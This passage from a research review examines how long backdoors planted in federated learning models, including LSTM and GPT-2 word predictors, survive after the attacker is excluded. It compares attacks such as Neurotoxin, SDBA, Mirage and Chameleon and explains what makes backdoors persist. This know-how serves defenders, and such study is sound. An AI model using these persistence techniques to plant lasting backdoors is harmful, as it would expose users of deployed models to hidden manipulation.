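The length of the attack matters about as much as its design. Extending the attack from 40 to 100 rounds made the ordinary backdoor last five to nine times as long, while using Neurotoxin in a 40-round attack made it last three to six times as long. After 100 rounds of attack with the phrases about roads, the ordinary backdoor lasted 159 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor 173, so an attacker with enough time gained little from Neurotoxin. The figure of 11 rounds therefore applies to an attacker whom the server removed almost as soon as the backdoor worked.

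How often the attacker participated had a smaller effect. When the malicious client took part only every other round, benign clients could undo some of its work in between. The lifespan fell from 17 to 11 rounds for the ordinary backdoor and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin.

Trigger length affected the ordinary backdoor and Neurotoxin differently. With an 80-round attack, Zhang and colleagues shortened the trigger from a three-word phrase to two words and then to a single common word. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32, while Neurotoxin's went from 123 to 93 and then 122.

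A one-word trigger is the most harmful of the three because many more users will type it. With the ordinary method it was also the most fragile, disappearing in less than half the time the attacker had spent planting it. With Neurotoxin, it was no longer the most fragile. The dip to 93 rounds in the middle has no obvious explanation, and since each lifespan is a single number with no margin of error, differences of a few dozen rounds may not mean much.

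Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the server could speed up forgetting by adding a little random noise to the model in each round, too little to harm its main-task accuracy. After a 40-round attack, the noise cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13, or about a quarter, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41, or about two fifths. Their explanation is that benign updates already disturb the ordinary backdoor's weights, so noise adds little, while benign updates barely disturb Neurotoxin's. Even with noise, Neurotoxin lasted more than twice as long as the ordinary backdoor did without it.

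Backdoors seem to last longer when the curvature of their loss is lower, but the evidence is limited. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoor had a highest curvature of 899 and a lifespan of 116 rounds, while Neurotoxin had a curvature of 210 and a lifespan of 405 rounds. The order was the same in a classifier of positive and negative tweets, where the ordinary backdoor had a curvature of 0.004 and a lifespan of 278 rounds, and Neurotoxin had a curvature of 0.002 and a lifespan of 416 rounds. However, the ordinary backdoor's curvature was over 200,000 times higher on the images than on the tweets, yet it lasted less than three times as long on the tweets, and the two lifespans were measured with different thresholds. Curvature may help to rank backdoors within one model and task, but it cannot be used to predict how long a backdoor will last.

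The longest lifespans came from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues taught the model to assign one class of ordinary pictures to another class. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack lasted 116 rounds after its last malicious update, and Neurotoxin lasted 279 in the main comparison (the figure of 405 comes from a separate one). On CIFAR-100, they lasted 943 and 1,723 rounds. The researchers attribute the gap between the datasets to each benign client's data having little to do with the backdoor when there were a hundred classes. The ordinary attack's result on CIFAR-100 shows that a backdoor can persist for hundreds of rounds even when the attacker makes no special effort to make it last.

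### Backdoors designed to last

Since then, making backdoors persist has become a research goal in itself. According to *A3FL* (2023), the success rate of the usual attack at the time dropped quickly once the attacker could no longer take part. Attacks designed to last longer work in a few different ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced FCBA, an attack that gives the model more complete information about the trigger. Like an earlier distributed attack, FCBA divides the trigger among several malicious clients, but in overlapping combinations. They measured ASR 120 rounds after the last poisoned update, rather than a lifespan.

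| Dataset | Earlier distributed attack | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 0.95% | 57.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the improvement is modest, and part of it may not come from the trigger. FCBA used 14 malicious clients that each sent one update, while the earlier attack used four. Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of poisoned pixels equal and also ran a version of the earlier attack that spread the poisoning over 14 rounds. That version persisted longer than the original, which fits the Neurotoxin result on attack length.

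Attackers can also make a backdoor last longer by choosing more carefully where in the network to put it. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) confines it to the layers of a language model that hold it best and, within some of those layers, to weights that benign clients rarely change. On the Reddit task with an LSTM and a 100-round attack, the attack success rate fell to 3% after 36 rounds for an ordinary backdoor, 118 for Neurotoxin and 166 for SDBA. With GPT-2, a larger language model, and a 30-round attack, it fell to 50% after 355, 391 and 565 rounds respectively.

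Neurotoxin and SDBA exploit orthogonality, while A3FL, Mirage and SPA adapt the trigger to the model. *A3FL* attributes the weakness of earlier adaptive triggers to attackers tuning them to their own local models and ignoring how the global model would change. Its trigger is meant to survive even when the global model is trained to resist it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, went further with Mirage, which makes triggered images look to the network like genuine members of the target class. Benign clients can then hardly remove the backdoor without damaging something they want to keep, much as with the attack on CLIP that aligned triggered images with real bananas.

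Li, Zhao and colleagues let the attackers take part between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, then continued benign training until round 3,000. Nine hundred rounds after the attackers left, the Mirage and A3FL backdoors both still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. The experiment ended too early to show how long either backdoor lasts.

The same experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors, whose ASR fell rapidly. Three attackers competed to make the model output different classes, and the reported ASR is their average. With ordinary backdoors, one attacker usually succeeded and blocked the other two, so the average on CIFAR-10 was only 32% when the attack window closed. A low average ASR in this setting therefore reflects competition between attackers as well as forgetting.

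Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, ran a test without the rivalry, using three malicious clients, the same attack window and the same 3,000 rounds. SPA also kept an ASR above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the window. Like Mirage, it pulls triggered images towards the target class in the network's internal representation. A3FL again did about as well, and the other attacks, including Neurotoxin, faded quickly. Zhu and colleagues say conventional backdoors usually fade in 100 to 200 rounds. SPA also remained effective when a single malicious client attacked for only ten consecutive rounds, whether at the start or the end of the window.

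*DOPA* (2025) reports even longer persistence with one malicious client and a 50-round injection period. ASR stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under several defences that limit the influence of unusual updates. Under trimmed mean, a stricter rule that discards extreme values before averaging, the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds.

With adaptive triggers, the persistence curves don't show how much of the measured ASR comes from the malicious client's training. Zhu and colleagues look for a trigger that already pushes the current global model towards the target class, and they describe this as exploiting a natural vulnerability of the model. If so, some of the ASR may not come from the malicious client. A model trained without the attacker might misclassify some of the same images, and forgetting would not correct those errors. Testing the trigger on the retrained reference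 would show whether this happens.

### Why lifespans from different experiments don't compare

These attacks can't be reliably ranked by lifespan because the experiments differ in almost every condition that affects it. The next table lists the conditions with the results. A dash marks a condition not stated with the result, and "ordinary" means a backdoor not specifically designed to last.

| Experiment | Clients per round | Length of attack | Stage of training | Benign learning rate | Measure | Result |
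|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 100 of about 83,000 | 1 update | — | 20 | No fixed threshold | A poor backdoor still effective after more than 20 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, Reddit, LSTM | 10 of 8,000 | 40 rounds | About round 2,000 | — | Rounds above 50% | Ordinary 11, Neurotoxin 67 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 1,000 | 250 rounds | Round 1,800, still improving | — | Rounds above 50% | Ordinary 116, Neurotoxin 279 |
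| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 10 of 1,000 | 200 rounds | Round 1,800, still improving | — | Rounds above 50% | Ordinary 943, Neurotoxin 1,723 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 | 14 updates (4 for the earlier attack) | After convergence | 0.1 | ASR after 120 rounds | Earlier attack 70.7%, FCBA 79.5% |
| Choe and colleagues, Reddit, LSTM | 10 of 8,000 | 100 rounds | After convergence | — | Rounds above 3% | Ordinary 36, Neurotoxin 118, SDBA 166 |
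| Choe and colleagues, Reddit, GPT-2 | 10 of 8,000 | 30 rounds | After convergence | — | Rounds above 50% | Ordinary 355, Neurotoxin 391, SDBA 565 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, images | 10 of 100 | 100-round window, 3 rival attackers | Round 2,000 | 0.01 | ASR 900 rounds after the window | Mirage and A3FL above 90% |
| Zhu and colleagues, images | 10 of 100 | 100-round window, 3 malicious clients | Round 2,000 | 0.01 | ASR 900 rounds after the window | SPA above 90%, A3FL similar |

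Even the figures in the attack-length column aren't directly comparable. In the Neurotoxin experiments, a malicious client took part in every round, so a 40-round attack meant 40 malicious updates. In the Mirage and SPA experiments, the server picked clients at random. Each malicious client had a one-in-ten chance of selection per round, so three of them would send about 30 updates over the 100-round window.

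The number of clients per round determines how much the server dilutes each malicious update. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with 100 clients per round instead of ten, still including one malicious client. After a 150-round attack, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 154. With ten clients per round and the same type of phrase, they had lasted 108 and 173 rounds after an attack of only 100 rounds.

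Clean accuracy indicates how far training had progressed. The CIFAR-10 model in the Neurotoxin experiments was only 67.5% accurate when the attack began and 76.9% accurate by the time the ordinary backdoor fell below the threshold. It was still far from fully trained, which favours forgetting. The models in the Mirage and SPA experiments were about 92% accurate on the same dataset, so benign training was likely to change their weights less.

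Benign clients in the Mirage and SPA experiments also used a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate that Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues used for images. The lifespan of A3FL's backdoor in particular depends on this setting, so the 900 rounds it lasted are partly due to the benign clients' learning rate.

The server can also have a learning rate, and a low one slows forgetting even if the benign clients train exactly as before. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the global model moved only a tenth of the way to the average of the clients' models in each round. If a full step would remove 5% of a backdoor's strength, that strength would halve in about 14 rounds. With a tenth of that step, each round would remove about 0.5%, and halving would take about 138 rounds.

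A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on the accuracy threshold. Zhang and colleagues usually used 50%, but had to raise it for sentiment classifiers, which have only two possible answers and can reach 50% by guessing. Choe and colleagues used several thresholds. When the server added weak noise, SDBA and Neurotoxin both lasted 25 rounds at the 50% threshold. SDBA lasted longer at lower thresholds, with 113 rounds against Neurotoxin's 63 at 30%, and 218 against 133 at 3%.

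Researchers don't agree on when to start and stop counting a backdoor's lifespan. *Chameleon* (2023) counts from the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning. Choe and colleagues' formula counts from the start of the attack, although their text counts from the end. The text must be right for the LSTM, because a backdoor that was active throughout a 100-round attack would have a lifespan of at least 100 rounds if counted from the start, not 36. For GPT-2, the choice changes the lifespan by at most 30 rounds, which is close to the whole gap between the ordinary backdoor and Neurotoxin.

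Zhang and colleagues' text ends a backdoor's lifespan at the first round when the attack success rate (ASR) is below the threshold, but their formula ends it at the last round when ASR is above it. The two definitions agree if ASR falls steadily, but not if it dips and recovers, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments. *STAIN-FL* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the rounds until ASR falls below a threshold and stays there, using five thresholds from 50% down to 20%. It also counts the rounds until ASR stops fluctuating, but this is less useful to a defender because a backdoor whose ASR settled at 95% would also count as stable.

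Choe and colleagues nearly replicated Zhang and colleagues' test of Neurotoxin. Both used Reddit data, an LSTM, 8,000 clients with ten per round, a 100-round attack, norm clipping and phrases about people from particular countries. At the 50% threshold, Zhang and colleagues measured a lifespan of 235 rounds and Choe and colleagues measured 61. Differences in other settings, perhaps the clipping limit or the learning rate, must account for this nearly fourfold gap, which is larger than many of the published improvements in durability.

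*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, makes comparisons between attacks much fairer by setting a common test procedure. The attack begins after the global model has converged and lasts for 300 rounds, and the server then trains for another 300 rounds to measure durability. This second period is too short to measure the full lifespan of the most persistent backdoors, and a 300-round attack is generous to the attacker, given how strongly attack length affected the Neurotoxin results.

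### What a defender can expect

Comparisons within a single experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, and they mostly agree. Forgetting is reasonably fast when the attacker planted a simple backdoor, had little time and did not prepare for exclusion, but it can be too slow to count as a defence when the attacker expected to be excluded. Preparing also takes little effort, since Neurotoxin adds a single line of code to an existing attack.

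Backdoors can persist even when the attacker doesn't design them to last. The ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-100 lasted for 943 rounds, and the one on Reddit lasted for 159 when the attacker had 100 rounds to plant it. A defender can shorten a backdoor's life by removing the attacker early. In the Reddit experiments, removing the attacker after 40 rounds instead of 100 cut the time the ordinary backdoor lasted afterwards by at least 80%.

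A defender who relies on forgetting should wait well beyond the published lifespan, because a backdoor at the 50% threshold that ends the lifespan still works on up to half of triggered inputs. In the shortest Neurotoxin experiment, the ordinary backdoor took 24 rounds to fall to zero, more than twice its lifespan of 11. Under weak noise, SDBA took almost nine times as long to fall to 3% as to fall to 50%. No standard multiplier converts a lifespan into a safe waiting time.

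Whether the wait is acceptable depends on how long a round takes and whether people use the model in the meantime. If a server ran one round an hour, 24 rounds would take a day, while 900 would take more than five weeks, and the A3FL, Mirage and SPA backdoors would still work at the end. An operator might easily accept a day's delay before releasing a model, but if the model were already on people's phones, they would be exposed to the backdoor throughout the wait.

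## How the remaining clients' data decide what is forgotten

Backdoor lifespans vary so much partly because they depend on the remaining clients' data. Continued training tends to remove what those data contradict and preserve what they support. Anything the data don't cover fades slowly, if at all.

A single excluded client can leave behind knowledge that the other clients' data reinforce, counteract or barely affect. Suppose its photographs included ordinary cars with correct labels, cars with a small red X that it labelled "bird", and a few odd-looking vehicles that no other client has photographed. The other clients have plenty of ordinary cars, so the model will continue to recognise those. Training on these cars also works against the backdoor that links the red X to "bird", because a car with the X still looks mostly like a car. The other clients' data have little bearing on the odd-looking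 vehicles, so the model may remember them for a long time.

### What remains of an honest client

The natural-forgetting experiment by Romandini and colleagues is a useful starting point because the client that left had done nothing wrong. It left a federation of 500 clients halfway through 100 rounds. Each client held about 100 training images from CIFAR-100, and the server picked 20 clients at random in every round.

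The client had few chances to influence the model, because a 4% chance of selection meant it would take part in about two of the first 50 rounds on average, as one of 20 clients each time. The researchers then tracked the model's accuracy on the client's own training images and its confidence, measured by how far its output probabilities were from equal across all classes.

With IID data, the model stayed more accurate and more confident on those images than the retrained reference until the end. With strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1), the difference disappeared after a few rounds.

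The non-IID model forgot faster, but apparently not because it had learned less. Romandini and colleagues compared models trained with and without one client. The gap in accuracy on that client's CIFAR-100 images was 10 points with IID data and 27 points with non-IID data (94.6% with the client and 67.3% without). On collections of aircraft and bird photographs, the gap was between 24 and 32 points however they divided the data.

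A likelier reason is that a model trained with federated averaging forgets between rounds even when no client leaves. If clients hold different classes, the mix of classes changes each round, and the model fits the current classes while losing some accuracy on the rest. Romandini and colleagues saw accuracy on one client's images jump when that client took part and fall while it was absent, although it stayed above the accuracy on test images. Excluding a client makes this kind of temporary absence permanent.

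The model also forgets useful knowledge from honest clients whom the server hasn't picked recently, and those clients have to teach it again. The CIFAR-100 models reached about 79% test accuracy with IID data and 71% with non-IID data, so a defender would not want to make the data non-IID on purpose.

### Knowledge that other clients share

To find out what an excluded client has really left behind, one has to separate what only that client taught from what the others would have taught anyway. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, do this with a score for each of the client's training images. If $f$ is the model trained with the client and $f^r_1, \dots, f^r_J$ are models retrained without it, the score of image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

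$$\text{mem}(x_i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Pr[f^r_j(x_i) = y_i]$$

The study used three retrained models. A score near 1 means that the model gets the image right only because the client supplied it. A score near 0 usually means that the other clients' data are enough for the model to get it right.

They then removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 federation and let the other nine continue training. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting model and the retrained reference on all of the removed client's images and on the 5% with the highest scores.

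| Dirichlet α | All its images, continued training | All its images, retrained | Top 5%, continued training | Top 5%, retrained | Test accuracy, continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 56.4% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 74.2% | 100.0% | 15.1% | 76.7% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 77.8% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 78.7% |

At α = 10, which is close to IID, the retrained model classified 77.8% of the departed client's images correctly without having seen any of them. Most of what the client taught could also be learned from the remaining clients' data, so no removal method should be expected to erase it. The remaining 22 points were the client's own contribution, and continued training removed almost none of it.

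The gap looks even larger among the top 5%, partly because the score selects images that retrained models get wrong. The figures for all the client's images are not affected by this selection.

Forgetting was complete when α was near 0 and each client held a single class. This is the best case for exclusion in the table, but the model was nearly useless, with 16.3% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. The complete forgetting also seems to contradict an experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier fine-tuned on nine classes still recognised most images of the tenth.

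The difference probably lies in how often the model wrongly predicts the missing class. Take the constant $b_D$ that a classifier adds to its score for a missing class $D$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a training step on an image of any other class changes it by

$$\Delta b_D = -\eta\, p_D$$

where $p_D$ is the probability that the model gives to $D$ on that image. A well-trained classifier gives the missing class almost no probability on pictures of the other nine. If $p_D$ is 0.001, each step lowers the score a hundred times less than if $p_D$ is 0.1. Ding and colleagues started with a good classifier, so fine-tuning had little reason to suppress the tenth class. In the one-class-per-client federation, the model was usually wrong, and each client also spent several passes over its data learning to give the same answer to everything. Both would suppress the missing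 class strongly.

The results for α = 0.1 are harder to reconcile, because Wei and colleagues still found a gap of 15 points between continued training and retraining, while Romandini and colleagues found no lasting difference. In the ten-client federation, the departed client was a tenth of the membership, and all nine others trained in every later round, so the mix of classes stayed the same. In the 500-client federation, the departed client had contributed very little, and a different 20 clients trained each time. The two experiments show that α alone cannot predict how fast a client's influence will fade, but they also used different datasets and networks, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

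### Why a backdoor fades sooner than honest data

Wei and colleagues also trained two CIFAR-10 federations of ten clients each. In one, an honest client with ordinary data later left, and in the other, a client with backdoor data did. After the client left, accuracy on the ordinary data fell only slightly, while the model quickly forgot the backdoor data.

Their explanation is that backdoor data usually conflict with the remaining clients' data and ordinary data don't. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of their account. They treat a backdoor as pure memorisation because no other client has anything like it. They also find that memorised images are the hardest to remove by continued training, which implies that the backdoor should have lasted longest.

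The two findings are consistent if forgetting depends more on whether other clients' data contradict an example than on whether the example is unique to one client. An odd-looking car labelled "car" may be unique to one client, but no other client's data train the model to label it differently. A car marked with a red X and labelled "bird" is also unique, but apart from the X it looks like thousands of pictures that other clients label "car", so their data contradict the "bird" label.

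Training on benign data can make a backdoor attack fail even if none of the images contain the trigger. Suppose the features of a car give "car" a lead of 3 points over "bird", and the trigger adds 5 points to "bird". The model then labels a triggered car "bird" by a margin of 2 points. If benign clients train on ordinary cars until the lead grows to 6 points, the trigger still adds 5, but "car" wins by 1 and the attack fails.

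ASR can therefore reach zero while the trigger's contribution remains intact. An attacker who returned would need to add only a little more than one point, instead of starting over.

Backdoor tests overstate how much exclusion removes because they measure the part of a client's contribution that the remaining clients' data are most likely to contradict. Researchers often use these tests to judge whether a removal method works in general. But even if the backdoor's attack success rate falls to zero after an exclusion, the model may still have nearly everything else the client taught it, including any poison that other clients' data don't contradict.

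### Benign images that erase a backdoor, and benign images that sustain it

*Chameleon* examines which benign images affect a backdoor's survival. Dai and Li gave an attacker seven pictures of cars in front of vertically striped walls, all labelled "bird". In round 3,000 of training on CIFAR-10, the attacker replaced the entire global model with a backdoored one. Dai and Li then deleted different kinds of images from the benign clients' data and measured how long the backdoor lasted.

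Removing the other car pictures made the backdoor last much longer, while removing bird pictures made it fade sooner. Removing any other class made almost no difference. Dai and Li call images of the original class (cars) "interferers", because they pull the model back towards the right answer, and images of the attacker's target class (birds) "facilitators", because they help the backdoor last.

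Facilitators can help the way real bananas did in the attack on CLIP. If the attacker has taught the network to represent a striped wall much like a bird, every benign bird picture strengthens the link from that representation to the answer "bird".

Deleting a whole class is a crude test, though. A model that no longer trains on birds may stop predicting "bird" for any input, which would lower backdoor accuracy even if birds had never sustained the backdoor. Similarly, removing cars may make the model lose the ability to recognise them. Halving the number of birds would have been more informative than removing them all.

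The attack that Dai and Li built on this idea is stronger evidence, because it leaves the benign clients' data alone. The malicious client mixes poisoned and correctly labelled images, then trains in two stages. The first stage trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns image $i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, with a *contrastive* loss:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{s \in S(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_s / \tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

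$S(i)$ is the set of images with the same label as image $i$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar representations from dissimilar ones. The loss falls when images with the same label have similar representations and images with different labels have dissimilar ones. Since the poisoned cars are labelled "bird", minimising the loss moves their representations towards those of real birds and away from those of real cars. In the second stage, the client freezes the encoder and trains only the final classifier.

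Another setting, $\beta$, is meant to give extra weight to images with the target label. The published formula puts $\beta$ inside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant and not affect training, so the attack presumably multiplies the whole term by $\beta$ instead.

After a 230-round attack, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds at the 50% threshold, compared with 283 for the best of three other methods. The backdoor for cars with racing stripes lasted 264 rounds, compared with 70. Dai and Li suggest that racing stripes vary more in position and colour than the walls, which makes it harder for the network to represent all the triggered images similarly.

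The value of $\beta$ that made a backdoor last longest also depended on the type of backdoor. Lifespan rose steadily as $\beta$ went from 3 to 12 for a pattern of added pixels, but was longest at 4 for racing stripes. A car with racing stripes looks so much like other cars that pulling it harder towards birds seems to leave it less well separated from cars. The attacker needs training on one class to reinforce the backdoor without training on the other weakening it too much.

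The same researchers found that a backdoor faded sooner when poisoned images made up more of each training batch. Li and colleagues had seen something similar with too much poisoned data in centrally trained classifiers, but had not settled why. *Chameleon* offers a plausible explanation. When an attacker trains mostly on poisoned car images, the network gets little training in distinguishing them from ordinary ones, so later training on benign clients' ordinary car images overwrites what it learned from both.

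### Rare inputs

An attacker can also avoid interferers by choosing inputs that benign clients rarely have. Wang and colleagues proposed such *edge-case* backdoors in 2020. As *Chameleon* summarises their argument, inputs from the tail of the data distribution are less likely to conflict with other samples, so backdoors built on them last longer.

The half-life formula for a single trigger weight shows how strong this effect could be. If one benign image in a million contains the attacker's feature with a correct label, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight halves in about 6.9 million steps, or almost 350,000 rounds at 20 steps per round. Client selection also makes the correction intermittent. If only one client in a federation of 500 has a counterexample, and the server picks 20 clients per round, that client takes part about once every 25 rounds.

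Real networks share weights between common and rare inputs, so they should forget faster than the formula predicts, but the CIFAR results of Zhang and colleagues roughly match it. Their attack relabelled one ordinary class as another, so the benign images that directly contradicted it made up about 10% of CIFAR-10 and 1% of CIFAR-100. The formula therefore predicts that a backdoor would last ten times as long on CIFAR-100. It lasted about eight times as long with the ordinary attack and six times as long with Neurotoxin. The attacks differed in length, and images of the target class were also rarer in CIFAR-100, so the agreement may be partly luck.

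Wei and colleagues found some evidence that a network stores what it learns from rare examples in weights that matter little to the remaining clients' data. They reset the roughly 5% of weights in a CIFAR-10 model that mattered least to that data. Accuracy on the most memorised tenth of the departed client's images fell to 29.6%, while on the least memorised 60% it was still 52.4%. When they instead reset the weights most important to the departed client's data, accuracy fell to between 19% and 29% in every group.

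This suggests that memorised examples depend more on weights that the other clients seldom change, although the researchers don't claim that these weights store only such examples. Neurotoxin puts its backdoor in similar weights so that it persists. What the model learns from an ordinary client with unusual data may persist somewhat for the same reason, without the client intending it.

An edge-case backdoor is triggered by a rare input that few users will ever supply by chance. It is therefore most useful to an attacker who can present the input deliberately, for example by showing a particular object to a camera.

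### Uneven data can hinder planting as well as survival

Some published results on backdoors and non-IID data concern *planting*, meaning how well a backdoor takes hold while the attacker is still sending updates. Others concern *survival*, meaning how long the backdoor works after the last malicious update. Only survival bears directly on exclusion, so results on planting are not direct evidence that non-IID data make exclusion work better.

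Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, studied planting. They varied the largest number of classes that any client could hold, $c$, out of $C$ classes in total, and defined a heterogeneity index

$$HI = 1 - \frac{c - 1}{C - 1}$$

which is 0 when clients can hold every class and 1 when each has only one. Half the clients in each round were malicious and put the trigger on half of every training batch. Across handwritten characters, tweets and CIFAR-10 images, the median ASR fell as the index rose, and results also varied more between runs. The researchers think that training on skewed local data exaggerates a client's ordinary features, which drown out the trigger.

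Attackers could largely avoid this by reordering their own training data. On uneven data, the attack worked much better when a malicious client put the trigger only in its last batch, even though this poisoned far fewer images. In the other arrangement, the client's own later batches had probably overwritten part of the backdoor before the update reached the server, so the backdoor was not inherently harder to learn from uneven data.

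Zawad and colleagues came closer to studying survival by making every client wait a minimum number of rounds between turns, to give the model time to forget. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 83% with a minimum wait of 10 rounds, 23% with 20 and 11% with 50. However, longer waits also mean fewer malicious updates.

The longer waits also don't fit the paper's standard CIFAR-10 setup, which had 200 clients and used 20 per round, so it would run out of eligible clients after ten rounds. Those experiments must have used more clients or fewer per round, and either change could affect ASR by itself.

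Uneven data can help attackers as well. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, point out that defences which reject or down-weight unusual updates usually assume IID data, which real federations seldom have. Their attack, F3BA, flips the signs of a few unimportant weights and adapts the trigger to the model. They measured ASR after every round with 4 malicious clients out of 20, so their results also concern planting the backdoor and don't show how long it would last after those clients were excluded.

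The most direct evidence on backdoor survival is a set of lifespans reported in *Chameleon*. The backdoor made a model trained on CIFAR-100 classify bicycles on a black background as castles. Dai and Li tested it with ordinary federated averaging and with FedProx, a variant meant to reduce the bias from non-IID data. Anticipate is an earlier attack that accounts for future benign updates. All lifespans are measured in rounds at the 50% threshold.

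| Dirichlet α | Chameleon, FedAvg | Anticipate, FedAvg | Neurotoxin, FedAvg | Chameleon, FedProx | Neurotoxin, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 661 | 229 | 112 | 1,522 | 472 |
| 0.5 | 261 | 193 | 230 | 422 | 187 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 137 | 214 | 508 | 250 |

Four of the five lifespans were shorter at α = 0.2 than at α = 0.9, which fits the idea that uneven data speed up forgetting. But Neurotoxin under ordinary averaging lasted almost twice as long at 0.2 as at 0.9, and three of the other four lifespans were shortest at 0.5. Each lifespan is a single figure without a margin of error. Changing α also changes the attacker's data, since a malicious client may have fewer pictures of the source and target classes to train on. Some of the differences in survival may therefore come from how well the attacker planted the backdoor.

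The next table separates the studies by what they measured.

| Study | Was the client still taking part? | Measure | Result with more uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romandini and colleagues | No | Honest client's influence | Disappeared within a few rounds |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Accuracy on honest client's images | Closer to the retrained reference, matching it only near α = 0 |
| *Chameleon* | No | Backdoor lifespan | Shorter in four of five comparisons from α = 0.9 to 0.2 |
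| Zawad and colleagues | Yes | ASR during the attack | Lower, but much less so if the trigger came last |

The evidence that uneven data speed up forgetting is fairly good for honest clients and much weaker for backdoors. I don't expect one rule to cover every backdoor, because uneven data change several things at once. They make the model shift more from round to round, which should help erase the backdoor. They may also leave whole rounds without any images of the source class, which would otherwise counteract the backdoor most strongly, or without any of the target class, which would otherwise reinforce it.

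A server is unlikely to be able to predict which effect will be stronger, because it cannot see its clients' data. Uneven data can also delay exclusion. Zawad and colleagues found that as clients' data became less alike, honest clients' weights differed more from the global model, sometimes more than malicious clients' weights did. A server that looks for outliers would then take longer to find the attacker, and the extra rounds of poisoning could outweigh any gain from faster forgetting.

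## How architecture and model size change forgetting

A server chooses the network its clients train, but it cannot see or choose their data. If some networks forget backdoors faster than others, choosing one of them would be an easy defence. Two sets of federated experiments seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In one, the larger network forgot most backdoors much faster, and in the other it kept them longest.

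### Two results that seem to disagree

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li repeated their striped-wall experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, which has 34 layers and about twice as many weights as their usual 18-layer network, ResNet18. The table gives lifespans in rounds at a 40% threshold, after a 230-round attack.

| Attack | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 215 | 13 |
| Neurotoxin | 221 | 7 |
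| Chameleon | 1,120 | 567 |

The first two backdoors lasted less than a tenth as long on ResNet34 as on ResNet18, and Chameleon's lasted about half as long. But when the trigger was a car's racing stripes, Chameleon's backdoor lasted longer on ResNet34. Dai and Li suggest that a deeper network is better at telling triggered cars from ordinary ones when the trigger varies from picture to picture.

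Lachnit and Karame compared three networks on CIFAR-10 using FCBA, the attack that splits a trigger among several malicious clients. VGG17 has 20 million weights, MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million and ResNet20 has about 270,000. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000. When benign clients used a learning rate of 0.05, VGG17 had a much longer maximum backdoor lifespan and a much higher maximum average ASR after the attack than the other two networks. They attribute this to VGG17's larger capacity, which makes it easier to hold the main task and the backdoor at the same time. The advantage disappeared when benign clients used a learning rate of 0.5.

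Model size only partly explains how well a model retains a backdoor. Raising the benign learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the highest average attack success rate after the attack by 48.2 percentage points on VGG17 but by only 5.4 on MobileNetV2, which suggests that MobileNetV2 had kept little of the backdoor even at the lower rate. Yet MobileNetV2 has 13 times as many weights as ResNet20, so if retention depended on the number of weights, we would expect MobileNetV2 to keep the backdoor noticeably better than ResNet20.

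### What else differed between the experiments

Neither comparison isolates size, and the two differ from each other in several ways.

| | *Chameleon* | Lachnit and Karame |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the networks | Mainly depth | Depth, width, type of layer, skip connections |
| Trigger | Natural (striped wall) | Artificial (pixel pattern) |
| Start of attack | Round 1,800 | Round 1,000 |
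| Malicious clients per round | 1 | 1 on average |
| Benign learning rate after the attack | 0.005 | About 0.015 in the runs where VGG17 stood out |

The learning rates can't explain the disagreement. The 0.005 comes from Lachnit and Karame's survey of published attack settings, and the 0.015 is their starting rate of 0.05 after 1,200 rounds of decay. A lower benign learning rate normally slows forgetting, so Dai and Li's settings should have helped preserve the backdoors that vanished from ResNet34. The later start should also have helped preserve them, because models tend to forget more slowly later in training.

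A learning rate that suits one network may be too high or too low for another. If every network is trained at the same rate, some of the apparent influence of architecture on forgetting may come from how well that rate suits each network.

The type of trigger is a more promising explanation. A network that learns more from benign clients' pictures of cars may overwrite the striped-wall backdoor sooner, but this wouldn't help it overwrite a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern that those pictures don't contain. This is only a guess, because neither experiment tested both kinds of trigger on the same pair of networks with the same attack.

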